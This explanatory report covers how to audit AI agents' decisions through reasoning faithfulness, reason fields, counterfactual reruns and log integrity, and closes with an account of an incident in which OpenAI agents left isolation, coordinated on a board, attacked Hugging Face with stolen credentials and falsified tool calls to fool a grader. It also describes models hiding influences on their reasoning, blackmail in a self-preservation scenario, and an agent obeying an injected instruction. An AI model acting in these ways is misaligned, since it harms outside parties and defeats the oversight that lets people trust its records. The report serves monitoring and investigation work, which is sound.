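A hint on a multiple-choice question is also unusually easy to use without writing anything down, because the model only has to copy a letter. This is more difficult on harder tasks. Suppose an agent must work out what an airline owes a passenger with nine bookings in three currencies. If the model can't do this in one go, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The written reasoning is then part of how it gets the answer, so a wrong exchange rate there would produce a wrong payment.

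By contrast, a model can decide on a refund from the words "cancelled by airline" without writing out any reasoning first. It may still write three careful sentences about the policy, but the decision needn't depend on them.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often individual reasoning steps were necessary for the answer. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary, and the paper calls this reasoning "decorative". For Gemini 2.5 Pro on school mathematics, the figure was 54%. An unnecessary step may still have contributed to the answer, since a model may be able to reconstruct a missing step from the others. But a reader can't assume that each sentence contributed.

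METR argued in 2025 that written reasoning can be highly informative despite being unfaithful. In Young's summary of this line of argument, the text can help people detect dangerous behaviour without mirroring the model's internal computation. This is plausible for a complicated plan, such as moving money through several accounts, because the agent probably has to write parts of the plan down. The argument gives little reassurance about a simple bias toward gold members.

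More reasoning doesn't always lead to more disclosure. When Gema and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B from medium to high, the share of answers that followed a cue without recording it fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change at its higher reasoning setting.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

Developers of the largest models can read the raw reasoning that they withhold from customers. OpenAI checks it for misbehaviour. Its researchers helped write a 2025 paper that described this way of monitoring agents as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

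OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a second model (the monitor) that reads Astra's reasoning is less able to tell what Astra did or what influenced it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline in ordinary conditions to shorter reasoning that often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Longer reasoning largely closed the gap with Sol on most tests. It didn't on two, because Astra gave reasons that seemed independent of the influence that had shifted its answers.

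Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. But OpenAI found that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. As models improve, fewer tasks will be hard enough that they have to write out their reasoning.

On one of the two health tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's, although its reasoning was less informative. This is roughly the reverse of what Young found, which suggests that a record should keep both the reasoning and the answer where possible. OpenAI also read the missed cases in another test and found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, not hidden reasoning.

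OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, and its documentation already recommends a newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside evaluators have less access. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra before its release, could read Astra's reasoning for two days but couldn't read Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

### Requiring a reason for every action

If providers withhold the reasoning, the airline can still get a reason from the agent by adding a required field for it to each tool, alongside the booking number and the amount. Spring's *Explainable AI Agents* (2025) describes a feature that adds an "inner thinking" field in this way, logs the text and removes it before the tool runs. Preloop's software, which asks people to approve agents' actions, shows them the agent's justification and stores it in an audit log.

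The case for making the reason field mandatory is that an action alone often doesn't reveal its purpose, so two coders could label the same status lookup differently. A short reason would usually resolve the disagreement. The agent also writes the reason before the result comes back, so it can't change the reason to fit the result.

The airline could also require the agent to choose a type for each action from a fixed list, such as "gather information", "check a claim" or "change a booking". A program could then count the types and compare them with the actions. If the agent labels issue_refund as "gather information", the scaffold can block the call without understanding the rest of the case. A written reason can also expose a false belief before the agent acts on it. If the agent writes "refunding Oslo, which the airline cancelled", a supervisor who knows that the airline did not cancel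 the flight can stop the payment.

The objection to requiring a reason is that an agent will always produce one. ConnectOnion, a company that makes software for agents, gives an example in *An Action Is Not a Reason* (2026). When it added a field called "reason", an agent that was checking a computer's operating system wrote that it needed to do so because the user had asked it to verify release readiness. When the company renamed the field "summary" and asked for a short action phrase, the agent wrote "Check the operating system". This is one anecdote from a vendor, but it shows that a field's name can be enough to make an agent write a justification instead of a description.

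In a typical tool call, the model writes the tool's name before the arguments, so it has already chosen issue_refund when it reaches the reason field. The reason might still affect the amount, but it comes too late to affect the choice of tool. Stricter rules for the reason field don't solve this. If the scaffold rejects reasons that are too short, the agent will write longer ones, but still after it has chosen the tool.

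The agent in run B never checked whether the airline had cancelled the flight, but "The airline cancelled this flight, so the fare is refundable" would satisfy almost any reason field. The form may therefore achieve little. The airline would learn more by asking for something a program can verify, such as the identifier of the tool result that shows the cancellation. The agent would then have to look up the flight, leave the field blank or invent an identifier, and the scaffold could detect an invented one. A valid identifier would show that the evidence was available, but not that the agent relied on it.

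### What a stated reason can support

A stated reason is most often useful as a lead. If the agent writes that it chose Oslo because Oslo was cancelled, the developers know to compare that sentence with the booking tool's output. This takes a minute and may explain the mistake. But the reason alone doesn't justify changing the tool, since it could be misleading.

A contradiction between the agent's stated reason and its action is stronger evidence, because the reader doesn't have to trust the agent. If the agent writes "I must check the flight status before paying" and then pays without checking, both facts are in the record. *Mind the GAP* (2026) proposes counting runs where the agent names a risk in its reasoning but makes a forbidden tool call anyway. The measure finds risks by matching text patterns, so a sentence explaining that there is no risk could also be counted as naming one. Similarly,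 OpenAI reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra often considered the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them. A contradiction shows that the agent didn't act on the reason it gave, but it doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did.

An admission, such as "she is a gold member, so I'll approve the voucher", is usually the strongest evidence of the three about the basis itself. Suppose gold membership made the difference in 200 of 1,000 voucher decisions, and the agent admits this in 80 of them (40%) but also claims to have relied on membership in 16 (2%) of the other 800. Then 80 of the 96 admissions are true, so an admission raises the probability that membership mattered from 20% to 83%. Silence lowers it only to 13%, because 120 of the 904 decisions without an admission depended on membership.

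The result depends heavily on the 2% rate of false admissions. If the agent falsely claimed to rely on membership in 20% of the other decisions, only a third of its admissions would be true. Planted-cue tests can estimate the 40%, but not the rate of false admissions, because they count only the answers that changed to match the cue.

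## Testing the basis of a decision by rerunning the step

The airline cannot tell from its agent's stated reasons what caused an action, but it can test a possible cause with an experiment. It restarts the run from a recorded step, changes one thing in the input, and checks whether the agent still takes the same action. The airline can use such a replay to find out whether the flight status affected the refund in run A, which the record did not show.

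### One step in three versions

The airline restores the input to step 3 of run A, which requires a record complete enough to rebuild it. It has the model choose its next action 20 times. Then it does the same with the looked-up status changed to "on time", and again with the passenger's claim removed, so that she asks for a refund without giving a reason. No money moves, because the airline only reads the tool call that the model requests and doesn't carry it out. Here are some invented results:

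| Input to step 3 | Refunds in 20 reruns | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 | |
| Status reads "on time" | 18 | 0.05 |
| Passenger's claim removed | 3 | 0.80 |

The effect of a change is the drop in the probability of the action:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{action} \mid \text{original}) - P(\text{action} \mid \text{changed})$$

This difference is 1/20 for the status (19/20 − 18/20) and 16/20 for the claim (19/20 − 3/20). The decision therefore depended mainly on the passenger's claim, although the agent had looked up the status. The agent would usually have paid her even if the airline's system had contradicted her.

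The airline reruns the unchanged input too because the model picks its words partly at random and might not repeat the refund every time. (The record of run A lists a temperature of 0, at which most reruns would be identical, so these counts assume a higher setting. At 0, a change that cut the probability of a refund from 95% to 60% could go unnoticed, because a refund would still be the model's first choice.)

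Twenty reruns are enough to detect the claim's large effect but not an effect as small as the one measured for the status. The 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.91 for the claim and from −0.15 to 0.26 for the status, so the status could still have had a moderate influence. To detect a real drop from 95% to 90% four times out of five, the airline would need about 430 reruns of each version.

The counts show how the agent tends to decide from this input, and the recorded refund was only one sample. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) gets closer to the original run by editing the prompt and reusing the random draws that produced the first output. This method requires access to those draws, so it suits people who run the model themselves.

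### Choosing what to change

A change should produce an input that the agent could receive in practice. If the airline deleted the status result but left the lookup in place, the agent might refuse to pay because the tool seemed broken. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, avoids removing steps for a similar reason. Changing the status to "on time" is better because the tool returns that result every day. Removing the passenger's claim is also reasonable, since people ask for refunds without explaining why.

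The airline could also rerun the step with the same words attributed to a different source. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kuan-Yen Chen and others took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

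Any change also has to be made in every copy of the information. If the agent wrote "she says the airline cancelled" at step 1, deleting the passenger's sentence leaves her claim in the history. Some copies may be in reasoning that the provider encrypts, which the airline can't edit.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two small Qwen models that had finished reasoning about whether to move a file that was either locked or unlocked. The researchers edited the reasoning to state the opposite about the lock. This changed whether the model moved the file in only one case, possibly because the reasoning still contained the original conclusions and plan. In the locked version, the edit still raised the log-probability of the move command by about a quarter as much as swapping the whole reasoning did.

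For the refund, the airline should therefore restart the step from a point before the agent writes "The airline cancelled this flight". If the airline kept that sentence and changed only the status, the sentence alone might determine the decision.

### Rerunning the reasoning

Replay is easiest on written reasoning, because nothing outside the model needs restoring. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) took one correct and one incorrect solution by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to each of 10 hard maths problems. For each sentence in a solution, they compared the final answers from 100 completions that kept the sentence with those from 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write a different one. They left out replacements that meant much the same as the original. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier conclusion changed the final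 answers more than sentences of calculation did.

In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until sentence 13, where it started converting the number to decimal. Completions from that point reached the right answer, 19, far more often. Stopping the model there and demanding an answer would not have revealed the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't done the calculation yet.

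*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to an agent that handles a company's email. The agent reads that the company is about to wipe it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each of four open-weight models, the researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and made 100 reruns per sentence.

Statements about self-preservation in these runs, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had little effect on the model's choices, although a reader would naturally take them as the motive. Macar and colleagues tested this by removing the statements and resampling. Because a model often repeats an idea after someone removes it, they kept resampling and used only the reruns in which the idea never came back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and the model's choices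 hardly changed without them. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence.

So an agent can state a motive that has little effect on its decision, and it can also leave out one that matters. However, the test covered only the sentences about survival, not the threat itself, because the emails about the wipe stayed in the input. Testing the threat would require editing those emails. The reruns in which an idea never returned may also differ in other ways from those in which it did. Macar and colleagues don't treat the finding as definitive.

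They also compared ways of editing the reasoning. Sentences they wrote to discourage blackmail, or took from other runs, usually changed the outcome very little. Blackmail fell much more, in some cases to zero, when they used sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself generated at that point in its reasoning. A small effect from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't affect the decision.

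Another of their experiments shows why deleting an input late in a run can fail to remove its influence. They gave a model exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and chose 40 pieces of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the opening sentences of each piece into a prompt with the same question but no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning, which remained in the text after the hint was removed.

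### Changing the evidence in agent runs

Medical records closely parallel the flight status. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) tested six models on 100 cases each. The agents used a tool to read a patient's chart one section at a time, and the researchers changed facts in the chart that the tool returned. All six made about seven or eight tool calls per case, but the best score for responding to the changes was only 0.273. GPT-5.4 scored 0.050, the same as when it had the chart in its prompt, so reading the chart through the tool didn't help it.

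A researcher can also replace an agent's recorded history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a study by Jiayuan Liu and others in which agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. When the researchers replaced most of an 80-round history with invented records of cooperation, one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. The behavior of weaker models changed less.

*The Why Behind the Action* offers a method that uses less compute and doesn't sample new actions. It feeds the history to the model piece by piece and measures how much each piece raises the probability of the action the agent took. It then looks for the important sentences within the most influential pieces. A drawback is that when two pieces contain the same information, the result depends on their order. In run A, the passenger's claim comes before the status, so the method could attribute the refund mostly to the claim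 even if the status alone would have led to a refund.

### Agents that give no reasons

Some models answer without writing out any reasoning, and asking them to explain first can change the answer. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that reconstructs possible reasons after the model has answered.

Watson runs a second copy of the agent's model with the same settings. The copy receives the original prompt and the agent's answer, and fills in reasoning that could connect them. For models that can't fill in a gap, Watson instead has the copy reason from the prompt and discards any attempt that reaches a different answer.

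Watson then checks the reasoning by masking one part of the prompt at a time, rerunning the original agent, and measuring how much the probabilities of the agent's words change. Another language model rejects reasoning that neglects the influential parts of the prompt or dwells on the unimportant ones. Watson collects at least 10 accepted versions of the reasoning and summarises what they have in common.

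Rombaut and colleagues used these summaries to give coding agents hints about where a bug was. AutoCodeRover then found the right place in 75 of 103 tasks, compared with 71 when the hints came from its answer alone. For OpenHands, the figures were 34 and 33 out of 57. Neither difference is statistically significant.

Rombaut and colleagues also compared Watson's reconstructions with the reasoning that Qwen3-8B writes in its "thinking" mode. The model gave the same answer with and without this mode in 307 cases, and a language model judged the two accounts equivalent in 212 of them. They suggest that Watson may be closer to the truth in the other 95, because written reasoning can be unfaithful. That is possible, but the comparison can't show which account is right. Watson's masking test is more solid. It supports claims about which parts of the prompt mattered, but the reasoning that Watson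 reconstructs to connect those parts is still a guess.

### From the next action to the final outcome

The refund table shows effects only on the agent's next action. Suppose in 16 of the 17 reruns without a refund, the agent asks the passenger why she wants one, she replies that the airline cancelled her flight, and the agent pays. The refund then happens in 19 of 20 runs with or without her original claim, so the claim has no effect on the outcome, even though its effect on the next action is 0.80.

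Finding this out requires continuing every rerun to its end, with working tools and someone to play the passenger. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, did this at 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment. At each point, they carried out every action the agent was allowed to take and followed it to its result, which gave 3,115 outcomes in total. They recorded whether the agent completed the task, what the interaction cost, and whether the agent made an irreversible error.

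After a change, the steps of the changed run soon stop matching those of the original. In the web-agent runs that Aghzal and colleagues tried to pair, the agent picked the same action in both versions only 28% of the time at the next step. A researcher can still compare how the two runs end, but not what happens at a particular step, such as step 10.

Many studies of outcomes test whether correcting a step would have made a failed run succeed. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrections to a step, reruns everything after it, and treats the step as responsible for the failure if any correction leads to success. This method can give the wrong answer for a harmless step, because a rerun may succeed by chance. If an unchanged rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding, five attempts have a 41% chance of at least one success.

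*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a placebo to avoid this problem. It replays the agent's original action through the same procedure, lets the agent continue, and subtracts the resulting success rate from the success rate with the corrected action.

Another difficulty is that rerunning an early step gives every later step a new chance to go differently. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message and issues a refund. Shah's software can redraw an action, force a particular one, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch the model. If it redraws the opening order lookup, fewer runs may end in a refund simply because the agent later gets another chance to ignore the instruction. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which redrawing the action still makes a clear difference.

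Mahale tested this rule on a simulated chain of four steps. The second step is a lookup, and the fourth acts on its result correctly 90% of the time. The first and third do nothing. If the later steps run with new random draws, redrawing the first step has exactly the same average effect as redrawing the lookup. Mahale instead reuses the original random draws for the later steps, which reduces the effect of the first and third steps to zero.

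The two methods identified different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs. Shah's rule always gave the step where the agent acted, while Mahale's measure was usually largest for the lookup. Mahale argues that both answers are defensible, since Shah's rule identifies the last chance to change the outcome and Mahale's measure identifies where the difference came from. An airline would need to say which of these it wants to know.

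A zero effect doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant either. In about one run in ten, the final step does the opposite of what the lookup indicates. In those runs, changing the lookup pushes the outcome in two opposite directions, and the effects cancel exactly because the outcome in Mahale's example depends equally on both steps.

### When either input would be enough

Changing one input at a time can also miss a cause when another input would have produced the same action. Imagine a different refund agent that pays if either the passenger or the status tool says that the airline cancelled the flight:

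| Chance of a refund | Claim present | Claim removed |
|---|---|---|
| Status "cancelled by airline" | 95% | 95% |
| Status "on time" | 95% | 5% |

Changing only the status has no effect on the decision, and neither does removing only the claim. Someone who ran just those two tests would conclude that the agent had ignored both. But the decision does change in the fourth cell, where the status is changed and the claim is removed, so either one is enough to support the original decision. Bogdan and colleagues say their method doesn't yet fully handle this sort of overlap between sentences.

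*AgentSentry* (2026) looks for actions that come from instructions hidden in a tool's result instead of from the user. It reruns the step in all four combinations, with the user's request masked or intact and the tool's result cleaned or unchanged. It runs each combination several times without carrying out any actions. If an action still appears when the user's request is masked but disappears when the tool's result is cleaned, the tool's result probably caused it.

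The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the effect of such a combination among its inputs by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change. In the table, whichever input changes first has an effect of 0 and the second 0.90, so each gets 0.45. Shah uses the same method for failures that need two mistakes, where testing each step separately would assign full blame to each. In a simulation with a true total of 0.91, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps responsible and about 0 to a third. His tests used only simulated causes and mock tools, so they don't establish how well the method works on real agents.

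Two inputs have four combinations, but 10 have 1,024, so in practice a tester has to judge which inputs are likely to overlap. The passenger's claim and the flight status are an obvious pair.

### Restoring the world around the agent

The airline needs only the stored input and the model to measure the next action, but to measure the outcome it must also return the booking system to its earlier state. According to *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), a snapshot should include the version of the search index and the states of the simulator, the tools and any random-number generators. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both an agent's context and its environment, but only where the software controls that environment. An airline can restore a test copy of its database this way, but it can't undo what has already happened to a passenger.

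Snapshots can also fail without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in a benchmark where tools fail at random, and used a fixed script instead of a model to continue from them. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The snapshot hadn't stored the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed, and saving it removed every difference.

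The final grade was the same in every case because the script kept retrying until a call succeeded. Nobody has shown how much such differences would affect a real agent, which might give up or try something else. Still, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sensibly argue that researchers should measure how well an unchanged replay matches the original run before they interpret a changed one. ReplayRCA does part of this by repeating every recorded action and checking that each result is byte-for-byte identical.

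If a tool always gives the same output for the same input, researchers can rerun the tool without rerunning the agent. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* reran all 11,007 calls that agents had made to a chemistry simulator. The reruns helped separate agents that had never produced the right value from those that had produced it but gave a different answer.

The model is harder to preserve than a simulator. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical random seeds to a model hosted by another company, and none of four repeated calls gave the same output. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls did. Four calls are a very small sample, but they show why an airline should compare how often each outcome occurs across reruns and not expect an exact repeat. If a provider retires the model version that decided a disputed refund, the airline can test only its successor,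 which may decide differently. If the airline uses an open-weight model, it can keep a copy.

### What the reruns cost

The number of reruns is the number of steps times the changes per step times the samples per change. A 40-step run with 10 changes per step and 20 samples per change needs 8,000 model calls, plus 800 for the unchanged inputs. If each rerun continues for another 20 steps on average, the total is about 185,000 calls. With 400 changes to test, around 20 would appear to matter by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

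Research on reasoning has required similarly large amounts of computation. The 20 solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 completions from each sentence would mean about 288,000 completions in total. Macar and colleagues call the computation required the main limitation of resampling and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

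They also used a design that needed less compute to study how a model judged job applications. They collected 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé, reran the model once from every sentence instead of many times, and averaged the results over sentences with similar meanings.

An airline could test its refund agent in a similar way. It could take 1,000 refunds that the agent paid for cancelled flights, change each flight's status to "on time", and rerun each decision once. If the agent still paid 900 of them, the airline would know that the agent rarely acts on the status, but not which individual refunds had depended on it.

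## Whether the record is complete and true

If the stored flight status at step 3 is wrong, a rerun of the refund decision tests a situation the agent never faced. Scanners, process measures and failure attribution have the same weakness because they also start from the stored steps. A record with all the right fields can still omit a whole run or include an action that never happened.

Four properties need separate checks, because a record can have any one of them without the others:

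- Coverage means that the record contains every run and every step. If the logging software drops step 2 of run A, the flight-status lookup disappears and run A looks like run B.
- Accuracy means that each recorded action took place and had the recorded result. If the agent can interfere with its tools, the record may show a lookup that never ran.
- Order and time have to be right too. If the status tool's clock runs a few seconds fast, the record may put the lookup after the refund.
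- Protection against later change means that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. Without it, an employee who expects a complaint could add a lookup to run B afterwards.

An investigation published in August 2026 had to consider all four, for agents that had tried to falsify their own transcripts.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one particular flaw. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 exchanged messages and files on an improvised board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed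 the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were behind it.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the records at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes two main sources. One was a copy of the board, which held roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. It had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, that included the agents' raw reasoning.

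### How much of the activity was there

The investigators began with far fewer transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 80 and then about 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection missed most of the attack. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and only three of those came from agents in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then tried to trace about 300 messages about the attack and succeeded with 25% of them.

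For the investigators' last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It collected the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the address of an entry on the main board. Of these 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from Sol. The investigators learned only on this visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts.

They again drew 100 random messages, and an AI agent searched the transcripts for the exact action that had written each one:

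| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Some of the six messages were later than the end of the agent's transcript, probably because the transcript stopped too early. Others came from a period that a reset of the agent's environment had wiped. (The report's detailed breakdown of these six adds up to seven.)

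The sample of 100 messages gives two estimates of coverage. The agents in the set wrote 99 of the messages, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. But the transcripts show only 93 being written, so the investigators put the share of activity they could read at a bit over 90%. The 95% intervals are roughly 95% to 100% for the first estimate and 86% to 97% for the second, so "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone justifies. A separate calculation suggests that resets removed 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board, which fits the second estimate.

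Tracing worked because the investigators started from the messages on the board and looked for the matching transcripts. If they had started from the transcripts, they could never have discovered that one was missing. An airline could do the same by picking 100 of the agent's payments from its bank statement and looking for the run that made each one.

However, the percentages apply only to the main board. An agent that read the board without writing left no message to trace, and one that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would appear in neither source. Agents also communicated in other places, though OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the same software service. The investigators found this estimate consistent with what they saw but didn't check it carefully.

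### Whether the recorded actions happened

Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. The investigators judged these falsifications to be small tests by the agents. The true share is probably higher, because the investigators' scanner missed some cases that they found in other ways. They looked for larger or subtler falsifications and found none. They argue that agents would have needed to get much better at falsifying tool calls before they could hide all signs of it, and that some intermediate attempts should have been visible. This is reasonable, but the scanner missed some of the simple tests, so it might have missed those attempts too.

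The agents did this because they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task. OpenAI's setup had no such grader. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning was always about fooling the grader, not people. This is a problem for grading agents on their transcripts as well as their results, because an agent that expects such a grade has a reason to falsify its transcript.

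The agents were more candid in their written reasoning than in their tool calls. A scan for agents that planned to manipulate their own reasoning found none, and the agents often wrote openly about what they were trying to fake. The investigators don't know why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. A company that doesn't receive its agents' raw reasoning would have had much less evidence.

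OpenAI writes in its own technical report on the incident that none of the manipulation attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But Wijk and colleagues, who received transcripts from OpenAI, write that agents altered outputs in those transcripts.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from the ones it shared, or if OpenAI means only that no agent changed an entry after the software stored it. An unchanged log can still contain a false result, because the software stored exactly what it received. The two reports don't show which explanation, if either, is right. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. The safest reading is that some entries were false when the software wrote them, and that nobody has found one that an agent changed later.

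### When each action happened

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for single actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't recover those with the time and computing power available. So they worked from moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. Between two such moments, they assumed that every message in the transcript took equally long:

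$$\hat t_i = t_a + \frac{i-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

Here message $i$ lies between messages $a$ and $b$, whose times $t_a$ and $t_b$ are known. If message 100 comes at 14:00 and message 160 at 15:00, the estimate for message 130 is 14:30. But if message 101 started a program that ran for 50 minutes, the true time of message 130 is closer to 14:55.

To test the method, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours, and repeated this about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the test provides little evidence about the long stretches between clusters. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the reconstructed times were off by a few minutes at most. The investigators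 still expect some estimates to be wrong by hours, mainly near the start or end of a run or where known times are sparse.

Such times can show how the attack developed over several days, but they are less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first. One scan found a falsified entry that seemed to be older than the board. The investigators think this apparent age was a mistake, possibly in the estimated time or the order of the transcript.

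OpenAI's report includes a table of timed events, which allows a partial check:

| Event (times in UTC) | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First message on the board, 8 July | About 23:00 | 16:01 |
| Agent finds Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
| First file read from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| First command run on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

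Three of the four times agree closely. The fourth may differ because the reports count different things as a message. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that discovered how to create entries about seven hours before it posted its first message, so OpenAI's 16:01 may be the time of a test entry. The investigators also report that the agent found two working credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI reports 14. The check isn't fully independent, since the investigators took some technical details of the attack from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines.

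### What could have changed afterwards

Agents often edited or deleted logs they could reach. This did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those through a separate mechanism. The investigators found no agent that had changed an earlier entry in its real transcript by 13 July, when the study period ended.

The investigators are less certain that the record of the message board is complete and accurate. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted the board, so they could probably have deleted or edited messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents changed anything important, partly because they had little reason to, but couldn't check because they had no transcripts from those days.

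A reset wiped the latest part of an agent's transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was looking at its own messages and didn't remember sending them. Without the board, nobody could have found the gap from the agent's memory or transcript.

### Who read the transcripts

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used roughly $400,000 of model credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of that length, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed teams of other agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could but had to take much of it on trust.

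So one of the two models in the attack analysed the evidence about it. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice Sol lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They did catch ordinary errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent description. Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators worry that their report may therefore be too charitable to the agents, or make them look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

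Some of the numbers depend heavily on how the scanner defined a behaviour. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents were counted as interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates of around 50% used a looser definition that also included some other ways of tampering with the grader. The classifier also didn't reliably separate altering transcripts from tricking the grader directly, so the investigators combined the two categories. They describe spot checks of their scans, which is weaker than measuring error rates against human labels. For several scans, they didn't have time to read much of the output.

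They believe a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. But nobody could have done the work by hand in six days, so the realistic alternative was a much smaller investigation.

Before this investigation, METR had described the access outside investigators need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and permission to run the models involved and search their training data with classifiers. For a deeper study, METR also wants experiments that remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

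At OpenAI, the investigators got nearly complete transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI had cut off access to the research model behind most of the attack, even for its own researchers, so the investigators couldn't restart one of the model's runs from a recorded step to test why it had acted as it did. The agreed scope didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.

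OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning. The rest appear as paraphrases, which readers can't compare with the original words. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

### Which conclusions hold up

The central finding, that OpenAI's agents shared information on a large scale and attacked Hugging Face, doesn't depend on Sol's judgment. The messages are on the board, and Hugging Face's own investigation connects the attack to OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the attack. It had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

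Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Matching each action with a tool call would test the transcripts more strictly than tracing messages did, because it would include actions that no agent had mentioned on the board.

The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it comes from one of Sol's scans. Unless the scan was badly wrong, though, the true number is in the hundreds. The missing tenth of the activity doesn't undermine this conclusion either.

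Gaps in the record matter more for claims that something never happened. One scan for agents that tried to warn a person about the cheating or the attack found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. This shows that warnings were rare, but an agent may have tried without anyone noticing, because some activity is missing and the scanner is unreliable.

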